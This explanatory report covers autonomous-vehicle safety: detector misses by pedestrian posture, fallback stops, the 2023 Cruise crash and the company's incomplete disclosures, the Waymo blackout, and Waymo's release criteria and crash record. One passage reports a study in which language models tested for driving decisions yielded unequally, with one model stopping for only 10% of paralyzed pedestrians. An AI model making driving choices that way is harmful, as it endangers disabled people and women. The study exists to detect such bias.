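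Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied how pedestrians' posture, rather than their identity, affects detection, using data on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The eight detectors they tested tended to miss people seen from the side and people standing with their legs together. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. A child waiting to step out between parked cars may have all of these disadvantages and also be small. The most accurate detector also had the smallest differences between postures, so developers did not have to choose between accuracy and fairness in that test.

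These studies used research detectors on single camera images. A robotaxi combines several sensors and records the same person many times a second, so the percentages do not show how often a robotaxi would miss a child. A company could repeat the comparison on its own system and count only the misses that last long enough to delay braking.

A car may also treat people differently after detecting them, particularly if it uses an AI model that has learned human prejudices. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer for drivers to yield. They tested general-purpose language models, which some researchers want to use for driving decisions, on 3,157 written descriptions of pedestrians about to cross. They then ran paired tests by adding a personal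 trait to each description.

Qwen-3, a small model, stopped in 92% of cases when the text didn't mention gender, 61% when the pedestrian was a woman and 10% when the pedestrian was paralyzed. Llama 3.1 stopped for 95% of paralyzed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of people in every other disability category, and GPT-4o treated nearly everyone alike. None of these models was a deployed driving system, and cars don't receive text descriptions saying that a pedestrian is paralyzed. The large differences between models still justify running such paired tests on any model before it controls a car.

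### Who sets the weights, and from what data

One objection to risk-sharing planners is that nobody can estimate harm precisely enough. If only total risk counts in the cyclist example, the car passes close to the cyclist when the harm is 0.6. When the harm is 0.7, the average risk is 4.7 on the close path and 4.5 on the wide one, so the car swings wide. Crash records cannot show whether the harm in a particular collision would be 0.6 or 0.7, and Geisslinger and colleagues concede that their risk model is simplified.

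But leaving harm out of the planner amounts to estimating that all collisions are equally bad, which is plainly wrong. Developers can instead check whether a decision stays the same under reasonable changes to the harm estimate. With equal weights for equality and total risk, the planner chooses the wide path for any harm to the cyclist between 0.5 and 0.7. Where the decision changes, the car can often slow down and stay behind the cyclist, which reduces everyone's risk but adds some delay.

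The weights raise a political problem because someone has to decide how much each ethical principle counts. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles can conflict. Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus on the weights and propose user studies, but they also consider letting individual users choose. That would let a buyer decide how much danger to impose on pedestrians who never agreed to it. In a survey, a majority who mostly drive could similarly outvote people who mostly walk.

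In a book reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, Paulo and Kirchmair argue that "we the people have to decide" such questions. Voters and legislators are unlikely to debate whether equality should have a weight of 0.05, but they could debate whether 30 fewer deaths justify ten more among pedestrians, and then set a limit on the harm to each group. Developers would have to show that their weights keep harm within these limits. Writing the weights down makes this possible. An ordinary planner also distributes risk, but no one has stated how.

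The hardest objection is that an accurate estimate of harm may need the personal traits that German and EU law forbid a car to consider when lives are at stake. Because the planner ignores age, a frail older pedestrian with an equal share of the estimated risk bears more of the actual risk. Age can also still affect the estimate indirectly, through mass. If the car estimated pedestrians' mass from their size, Δv in a 36 km/h collision would be 35.5 km/h for a 20 kg child and 34.3 km/h for a 75 kg adult.

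Developers could use one harm estimate for all pedestrians and set it high enough for a frail person. The car would then give every pedestrian the room an older one needs, without classifying anyone. Trips would take longer, and people in vehicles could face more risk. Raising the estimated harm to the cyclist from 0.6 to 0.7 was enough to send the car toward oncoming traffic.

Developers would still need information about personal traits to check the result. Li and colleagues had to label the children in the images before they could measure how often detectors missed children. A company can keep such labels in its test data without including them in the software that drives the car.

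## Stopping safely, and the Cruise crash of 2023

A planner that shares risk among road users is designed for a car that can keep driving. Sometimes the car cannot or should not continue, for example because a sensor has failed, heavy rain has taken it outside its operational design domain (ODD), or it has hit something. People expect a driver in this position to stop where the car endangers nobody, and to check before moving again. Engineers have two terms that cover the stopping but not the check. A minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that a vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot or should not continue. A minimal risk maneuver is the driving that takes it there.

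### Three places to stop

A car in trouble can stop in its lane, pull over to the shoulder or curb, or "limp" to a safer place such as a parking lot. Each option puts different people at risk.

| Option | What the car must still be able to do | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brake, and preferably steer | The passengers, drivers coming up behind, and anyone waiting for an ambulance that the car blocks |
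| Pull over | Change lanes and detect what is beside it | Cyclists, pedestrians and others at the edge of the road |
| Drive on to a safer place | Drive for minutes with a fault or outside its ODD | The passengers and everyone along the route |

Stopping in the lane is much more dangerous on a highway than on a city street because approaching drivers need more distance to stop. A driver who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 113 m to stop from 110 km/h, but only 35 m from 50 km/h.

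*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) argues that a car needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, because different faults leave it with different abilities. According to the summary of that paper in *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026), whether a condition is acceptable depends on how often cars have to stop, how dangerous the stopping place is, and how quickly somebody resolves the situation.

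The safest maneuver depends partly on how soon help can arrive, and therefore on how many recovery crews the company pays for. Suppose that in any given minute another vehicle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the stopped car, and that limping to the next exit carries a 0.5% risk of a crash. Waiting 20 minutes for a recovery crew carries a risk of about 2%, so the car should limp. If the crew needs only four minutes, the risk of waiting falls to about 0.4%, so the car should stay.

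### What the standards specify

The usual definition of a minimal risk condition comes from J3016, the SAE International document that also defines the levels of driving automation. As the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) reproduces it, the condition is meant "to reduce the risk of a crash", which does not require the lowest possible risk. The British standards body, BSI, adopted a similarly weak requirement when it revised its own glossary. In its *Minimal risk condition* (2020), the January version describes a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised", while the June version requires only a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, adds that J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope, so reaching a minimal risk condition is not in itself evidence of safety.

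The definition also leaves open what a car has to achieve. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), distinguishes two possible meanings. The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach given all its limits, including those of its driving software. The expected condition is the state it should reach given the limits of the road and the rest of the vehicle, leaving aside any limits of the software.

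Suppose a car's steering works and the shoulder is free, but its software cannot change lanes in heavy traffic, so it stops in the middle lane of a highway. The car has reached its attainable condition but not the expected one. Smith finds that J3016 defines "minimal risk condition" in the attainable sense, although people often use it in the expected sense. Under the attainable definition, the standard is easier to meet for a car with weaker software.

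ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) classifies the maneuvers for light vehicles of levels 3 to 5. It separates stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder and gives general principles for choosing between them based on the state of the vehicle and the traffic. It doesn't cover how the car detects that it needs to stop. A second part, still a draft, adds minimum requirements and test procedures for shoulder stops.

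UN Regulation No. 185, which the UN forum adopted in June 2026, specifies even less about the maneuver. According to a summary of draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation specifies when a car must reach the condition, but not how or where. The guidance expects the car to come to a full stop with the parking brake on. Its examples are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. All three options in the table above therefore count, and the manufacturer has to justify its choice in the safety case.

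The UN text calls the state a "mitigated risk condition". In May 2026 the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of its tables with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs records the change without giving a reason, but the drafters probably chose "mitigated" because it means only that the car has reduced the risk. UN experts had been uneasy about the older wording for years. In UNECE's *FRAV status report* (2020), they preferred the weaker "minimal" to "minimum" because the maneuver responds to road conditions and the best available solution.

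In the same month, the drafters settled on a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in the corresponding table of the parallel global regulation, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary. The summary does not specify what happens at the threshold, so it may not be a cap on braking. If it were a cap, a car at 100 km/h would need 96 m to stop, compared with 55 m at 7 m/s². Gentler braking gives the driver behind more time to react but keeps a faulty car moving longer.

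### Unsafe stops and the duty to report

The UN rules rely heavily on manufacturers reporting what happens on the road. Manufacturers must report, for example, when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. In an April 2026 comment, SAE noted that they do not have to report a car that reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe place. SAE added that they also do not have to report conflicts with other road users while the car is in the condition (comment summarized by GlobalAutoRegs).

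SAE may have meant this as a criticism of the rules or as a reason not to ask manufacturers for such reports. Either way, a car that stops just beyond a blind bend has "achieved" the condition, so its stop is not a failure under this item. If a truck then hits the car, the manufacturer would presumably have to report the crash, but the regulator would not learn about any earlier stops where a truck driver braked in time.

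The published lists of later amendments don't mention a new duty to report unsafe stops. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists changed fallback requirements, but the entry is too brief to show whether SAE's point had any effect. The guidance on the regulation could still address that point, and the forum will consider adopting the guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). But guidance cannot create new obligations, so manufacturers could decline to report these stops.

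### Moving again

Kröger and Brettin's August 2026 paper starts with a private car that has already stopped, which is where most work on the subject ends. They list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk maneuver in three groups: failures within the ODD, reaching the edge of the ODD, and events the designers did not consider. They asked small groups of experts to work through five of these reasons as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car still has power and whether a remote operator can reach it.

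In most of the cases, the car could stop as intended, but the stop did not always remain safe because the traffic around it changed. An operator may then have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. During the move, the connection might fail, the faulty car might swerve into a faster lane, or other drivers might not expect a stationary car to start moving. Kröger and Brettin suggest avoiding this dilemma by excluding from a car's ODD any road where it could not stop acceptably, even if it can drive there well.

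Existing rules give the operator little help with this choice. EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to be involved. German rules require the remote operator to check the maneuvers the car proposes, while Swiss rules require a driver on site if the car cannot move off by itself. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed procedure for what should happen next, particularly when the fault remains.

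The paper's evidence comes from brainstorming with at most eight participants, and the risk levels in its diagrams are meant as illustrations, not measurements. It is more useful as a list of decisions manufacturers have to prepare for than as a guide to making them. It also calls it paradoxical that a technology meant to remove human error depends on a person at the most difficult moments.

### Nine seconds in San Francisco

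Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After its worst crash, it hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told regulators. Cruise (2024) then filed both reports with a state regulator, with parts of the engineering report blacked out.

On the evening of October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, at the junction with Market Street. When the light turned green, both set off across the junction. A woman then began to cross the street on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The table combines Exponent's timeline with the one Koopman assembled from the two reports. Time zero is the moment the Cruise car hit her.

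| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman enters the crosswalk ahead | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 22 km/h |
| −4.7 s | She stops in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocks her way | 24 km/h |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it | 30 km/h |
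| −0.25 s | The Cruise car sends its first braking and steering commands | 31 km/h |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her, and its software registers a side impact | 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 s | It stops | 0 km/h |
| 1.83 s | It moves off to pull over, dragging her underneath | Up to 12 km/h |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the car's motion | Moving |
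| 5.8 s | The software detects a problem with the wheels and begins another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, about 6 m farther on | 0 km/h |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

### Could the car have avoided the first impact?

Exponent estimated that a human driver needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and more than another second to brake to a stop from this speed. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts, so a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Judged against a reference driver with those reaction times, the Cruise car's first impact with her would count as unpreventable.

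Software can react faster. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have missed the woman if it had requested braking 0.78 s before the impact, at the moment she landed in its lane. That would have required an instant reaction, but the car's camera had captured the Nissan hitting her two seconds earlier. The Cruise car was then about 23 m from the point where it later hit her. At 28 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops within about 8 m, so the Cruise car could have stopped some 15 m short of her if it had responded to the first crash.

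Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's crash. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own measurements. The software had all the information it needed to anticipate the Nissan hitting the woman. The paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path.

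Koopman also criticizes the car for speeding up from 9 to 22 km/h before anything had gone wrong, while the woman was crossing its lane. It sped up because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. A driver who had slowed down would have had more time when she came back.

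### Why the car pulled over

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by estimating what the car had hit and on which side. It treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so its failure to recognize the woman in the last moments did not affect the response. But it also misjudged where the car had hit her, which did affect the response. Just before the impact, she was so close to the bumper that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

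A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the supposed side collision triggered an "outermost lane stop", which takes the car to the edge of the road and out of active traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have been enough. But the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not register the position as valid and the car drove on.

Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault contributed. Each component did roughly what its designers intended, given what it detected and what the map contained, so this was the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers.

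A different part of the fallback system finally stopped the car. Cruise had five "degraded states", ranked by how well a car could still drive. In the first two, the car could keep operating or return to base. In the third, it pulled over. In the fourth, it slowed gradually to a stop while steering away from places such as junctions, and in the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane. The woman's body made one wheel turn differently from the others, which put the car into the fourth state. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

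A weakness of the design was that the ranking depended on the car's remaining ability to drive, which was intact just after the crash. None of the five states described a car that was fully able to drive but must not do so because of where a person was.

### The requirement and the expectation

Cruise's engineers had good reasons to want a damaged car out of traffic. A car standing in a lane can cause another crash and block ambulances, and the city had repeatedly complained about stranded robotaxis. Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design. Cruise then required the car to move out of active traffic after certain events, if it could still drive. The car did so until its wheels slipped, and it came to a stable stop.

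A driver who may have hit someone was expected to stay stopped and check. Exponent accepted this standard, finding that an alert human driver would have known about the impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". The car therefore did worse than a careful driver after the collision, even if it had not done so before.

The definition in J3016 makes this failure easy to overlook because it concerns the risk of a crash, and here the crash had already happened. Moving to the edge of the road probably reduced the risk of another crash. The definition does not cover the added injury to someone already under the car, although that injury would be harm under ISO 26262.

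A rule on leaving a minimal risk condition might not have helped either. The car's first stop lasted a twentieth of a second. The software classed the location as unsuitable, so by its definition the car had not yet reached the condition, and the rule would not have applied.

Koopman proposes a requirement closer to the expectation. Before moving at all, the car would have to know where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath it. After a collision, it should also wait briefly for a remote assistant. Cruise's assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the hood. If the car had waited half a minute, people who had reason to think somebody was hurt could have decided whether it should move. The wait would have blocked one lane.

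Engineers could test this with a dummy lying partly under the front bumper, where the lidar cannot detect it. The car passes if it stays still until a person confirms that it may move. Engineers would have to repeat the test with errors in the map, because with a correct map the Cruise car would have detected that it was already in an acceptable place and stayed there, passing the test despite misjudging the collision.

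In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. The remedy was a software update to keep a car stationary after a crash of this kind.

### What Cruise left out

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. According to Quinn Emanuel, the company intended to show officials a 45-second video of the whole event and answer their questions. Nobody planned to point out the dragging. In three of the meetings that day, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The city's transport, police and fire departments did see it and discussed the dragging with the company.

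Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact. They showed journalists a clip that left out the dragging, and the company claimed in a background statement for the press that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. The car had stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. The employees who drafted the statement that night did not know about the dragging, but the company kept using the statement the next day, after it had the full video. Its first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging either.

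California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, then resigned, and that the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff. The US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those investigating the company.

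Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but no proof that anyone had meant to mislead them. Cruise commissioned the review and the lawyers did not interview the regulators, so the findings call for some caution. Koopman says the failure to disclose, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service.

The omission also mattered for safety, because the dragging revealed a defect that every car in the fleet shared. The first impact raised questions about prediction and braking. Cruise kept its other cars on the road after the crash, and a regulator who knew only about the first impact had little reason to object. A rule that relies on manufacturers' reports, as the UN regulation does, works only if the reports cover what the car did before and after the collision.

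### Many cars stopping at once

One remedy for the Cruise crash is to have cars stay still and ask a person when they are unsure. In a fleet, this creates a problem that engineers cannot find by testing a single car.

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo's robotaxis began to stop in the street with their hazard lights flashing. The company suspended its service that evening, saying it wanted emergency workers to have clear access. Mission Local (2025) reported that the cars were back on the roads Sunday afternoon.

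Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant for a "confirmation check" before it proceeds, and the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, according to a Waymo statement quoted in a news report on LexisNexis. The answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

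Such a delay can grow quickly. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars sends five requests for help a minute on an ordinary day, and an assistant takes one minute to answer each. If the requests are independent, more than 15 cars will need help at the same moment only about 0.007% of the time, so a team of 15 is almost always enough. If a blackout makes every car eight times as likely to need help, requests arrive at up to 40 a minute, but the team can still answer only 15. After ten minutes, about 200 cars are stopped in the street, and a car that requests help then will wait about 14 minutes.

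No car in this example is faulty. Each stops for a good reason, and on an ordinary day each would move on within a minute or so. The staffing calculation fails because it assumes that requests are independent, but a blackout is a common cause that affects the whole fleet. The blackout also lengthens the time each car stands in traffic, one of the three factors Gyllenhammar and colleagues use to judge whether a stop is acceptable.

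Pulling over is also harder for a fleet. As the blackout continued, Waymo told its cars to "pull over and park appropriately" so it could bring them back to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). At 7 m per car, 300 cars need about 2 km of free curb, which few city districts have on a Saturday evening. Kröger and Brettin analyzed only private cars, but they mention shoulder space for several vehicles as an example of the additional problems fleets would raise.

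After the blackout, Waymo announced a fleet-wide software update to let its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders. Sending fewer requests to remote assistants shortens the queues, and the 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage, although assistants may have confirmed some of them. But a car that sends fewer requests relies more on its own software, as the Cruise car did when it pulled over. The two cases differ in how much harm a mistake could do and in what information the car already has. A car that has just hit something should wait for an assistant even if its software reports high confidence, whereas a car at a dark signal with no one in the junction usually has little reason to wait.

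Asking a person can also fail. In the Austin school bus incident, an assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer. A company therefore has to decide which situations justify asking, and show that it can answer every such question on the worst day it expects.

The UN regulation has a paragraph on unreasonable disruption of traffic, and its drafters were still revising the guidance on it in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Waymo has a release criterion for obstructing traffic. Neither helps much with a blackout unless someone tests the fleet and its assistants together. In a simulation, engineers could switch off every traffic signal in a district, use the company's real number of assistants, and count the cars still stopped in traffic after ten minutes.

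In the report on LexisNexis, Koopman argued that regulators should go further and, after a failed response to a blackout, demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also block streets and cut the radio links, leaving no assistant able to answer. Each car would then have to choose its own stopping place without knowing where the others had stopped.

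## How Waymo decides that a release is safe enough

A company can always do more testing, but at some point it has to decide whether to put new software on the road. Under the usual definition of safety, it has to judge whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to make that judgment. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's twelve criteria for approving a release and the people who apply them.

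### The twelve criteria

Six of the criteria mainly check whether the company has done its safety work.

| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Engineers have analyzed hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse, and have verified the resulting safety requirements |
| Cybersecurity | Engineers have assessed how easily someone could attack the service and how much harm this could do, and are dealing with serious weaknesses |
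| Verification and validation | Each requirement has passed its tests, or someone has assessed the risk of releasing the software without a pass |
| Conservative severity estimates | Engineers have dealt with every relevant software bug, judging each by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Someone is tracking every risk that remains above "very low", with a deadline for resolving it |
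| Field safety | Staff watch the cars on the road for new risks and can suspend all or part of the service |

The other six concern how the car behaves in traffic.

Collision avoidance testing puts the software into conflicts that other road users start. Engineers compare the result with that of a reference driver, such as Waymo's NIEON model of an attentive human. In each scenario, the software does better than the model, equally well or worse, depending on whether it crashes and how likely an injury is. Waymo then grades scenarios in groups, each with its own pass mark. Suppose a group contains 100 scenarios with pedestrians, and the software does better in 30, equally well in 65 and worse in 5. The group might pass comfortably despite those five. If all five involved children stepping out between parked cars, engineers could not tell from the group's score.

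Predicted collision risk is an estimate of how many crashes the release will have per million miles at each level of severity. A new release has driven few miles, so the estimate also draws on crashes and near-crashes from earlier testing and operations, and on simulations of how those events could have turned out. Reviewers compare the estimate with human crash rates and consider how confident they can be in the difference. They also check whether the release does worse than the previous one and how it handles particular kinds of interaction.

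The impeded progress criterion covers cars that stop or slow down when they shouldn't, and cars that get stranded and have to be retrieved. Waymo sets target rates for such events near fast roads, for delays to other vehicles, for cars that staff have to recover, and for the crashes these events might cause. Unlike the definition of harm in ISO 26262, the criterion treats obstruction as a harm even when nobody is injured. However, the published wording doesn't distinguish between delays to fire engines and delays to commuters.

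To check that a release follows the rules of the road, Waymo translates traffic laws into testable requirements and sets pass marks for groups of scenarios. For the rules it considers most important, it also compares the expected number of violations per mile, or the success rate per encounter, with a target. Reviewers then examine a sample of the events individually. A high success rate can still mean regular violations, since a fleet that encountered 1,000 stopped school buses a day and handled 99.9% of them correctly would pass one illegally every day.

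Reviewers assess the criterion for vulnerable road users by using the other criteria's results for pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, rather than a separate test. They then judge whether those results are good enough overall. This makes them less likely to overlook bad results with pedestrians because the results with cars are good. But the published criterion doesn't divide pedestrians into smaller groups, so it doesn't require a separate result for children or wheelchair users.

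The high-severity assessment concerns scenarios likely to cause serious injuries. Reviewers ask whether the tests cover the foreseeable scenarios, how often the company is still discovering new ones, and how the software performs, both when it starts the conflict and when it responds to one that someone else started. A falling rate of discovery suggests that few such scenarios remain unknown, but only in the conditions where the cars have been driving. A company that had tested only on city streets would learn little from it about freeways. Waymo also gives priority to scenarios that occur more often than a threshold, which the paper prints as "X%".

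### Who approves a release

Three groups within Waymo share the decision. Each criterion has an owner, a specialist who proposes targets and writes a report on every release. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews the reports and recommends whether to approve the release. The Safety Board then decides and is accountable for the result. The targets go through the same three groups, and Waymo sets or reconfirms them before each evaluation. Otherwise, the board could see the results first and choose targets that the release already met.

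The board weighs the twelve results together by judgment because, as Favarò and colleagues explain, nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into a single number. No criterion formally outranks another, and one failing indicator is seldom enough to make the risk unreasonable, though single events have blocked releases and restricted existing services. Waymo first uses new methods for information only, then makes them formal criteria once it trusts them.

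The board can also approve a release with conditions. It can exclude certain weather or roads from the operational design domain (ODD), introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow fewer miles in cities where it is less certain of the software. These measures give the company time to notice a mistake before it has done much harm. If a release caused one injury crash per million miles, a cap of 500,000 miles would limit the expected number of such crashes to 0.5, but it would not make the car any safer for an individual pedestrian.

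The paper contains no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators will have to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. This is a good reason not to propose numbers for the whole industry, but it doesn't explain why Waymo withholds its own, which it must already have to run the process. Britain also declined to set a numerical target, partly because its trials will be small, but that reason doesn't apply to a fleet of Waymo's size. Koopman (2024) writes that a company can earn trust by, among other ways, stating its release criteria in advance and tracking the metrics. Waymo has published its criteria, but without the targets an outsider can't tell whether a release passed easily, passed narrowly or went ahead despite failing some of them.

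### Positive risk balance and the miles it takes

The criterion for predicted collision risk comes closest to positive risk balance, which requires less total harm than human drivers cause. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) observes that people usually express positive risk balance as a lower death rate. It recommends also comparing injuries, using figures from similar driving conditions, and checking whether the risk has shifted to vulnerable road users.

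Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare because they are rare. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cites the classic paper on this problem, *Driving to Safety* (2016), in support of measures other than side-by-side comparisons. By the Poisson reasoning in ISO 21448, driving N miles without a death gives 95% confidence that the death rate is below about 3/N per mile. Human driving in the United States causes about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death (3 / 0.000000011) to show that it was no worse.

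By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance the calculation requires if nobody has died. But a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 was the first fatal one to involve a driverless car, according to NBC Bay Area. One fatal crash raises the required distance to about 430 million miles, and two to about 570 million, regardless of who was at fault. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

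The mileage a fleet needs depends as much on the benchmark as on the number of deaths. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo's cars have done little or no driving. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice the national figure. To show that its rate is lower than this, a fleet would need only 136 million miles without a fatal crash, or 215 million with one. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a conclusion about deaths and does not report them as a separate category.

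Showing that a fleet is somewhat safer than human drivers takes far more driving than showing that it is no worse. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles, it would have to drive more than 10 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference.

These miles also have to come from comparable software. A fleet driving five million miles a week would take about a year to cover 270 million, and the company would probably have updated the software several times by then. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a positive risk balance in the past doesn't guarantee one in the future, because an update can introduce a serious problem. Companies therefore need evidence from events more common than deaths, and a way to predict how a new release will perform.

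### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are common enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. The table shows how many crashes Waymo's cars had through June 2026 and how many Waymo would expect average human drivers to have over the same distance. The 95% intervals come from a Poisson calculation on these counts that treats the human figures as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
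|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. The intervals do not cover errors in the benchmark, though, and a fair benchmark is difficult to build. Waymo starts with police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For the any-injury comparison, it also corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles whose mileage is in the benchmark. Without this step, Waymo's crash rate relative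 to human drivers would appear up to twice as high as it is.

Teoh and colleagues instead read the reports that companies filed with the federal regulator between 2021 and 2024, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. This agreement is good evidence because the two methods have different weaknesses, although both depend on Waymo's mileage figures.

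The results agree less well for individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo calculates that it had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The IIHS study's figures imply a reduction of about 76% in injury crashes, and the study found a reduction of only 35% in police-reportable crashes of all kinds. Much of the difference comes from the human benchmarks. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study, which covered the wider urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the streets its cars use, but the estimated reduction depends heavily on which benchmark is chosen. In Austin, the IIHS study found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this finding is based on very few miles.

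Some of the improvement comes from empty cars, since 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved a Waymo car with nobody in it, so fewer people could be hurt. Empty cars can't explain most of the improvement, because airbags deploy whether or not a car has passengers, and crashes with airbag deployment also fell by 82%.

The record is weakest for rear-end crashes. They account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes, and their rate is only 48% lower than for human drivers. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the drivers who hit Waymo's cars may have been inattentive, but unnecessary braking by the car ahead also causes such crashes, and the counts don't separate the two causes.

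The record also covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence that Waymo's cars are safe on freeways, where they have driven into closed lanes. It compares the cars with average drivers rather than careful and competent ones, although a careful and competent driver would have to cause 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match them.

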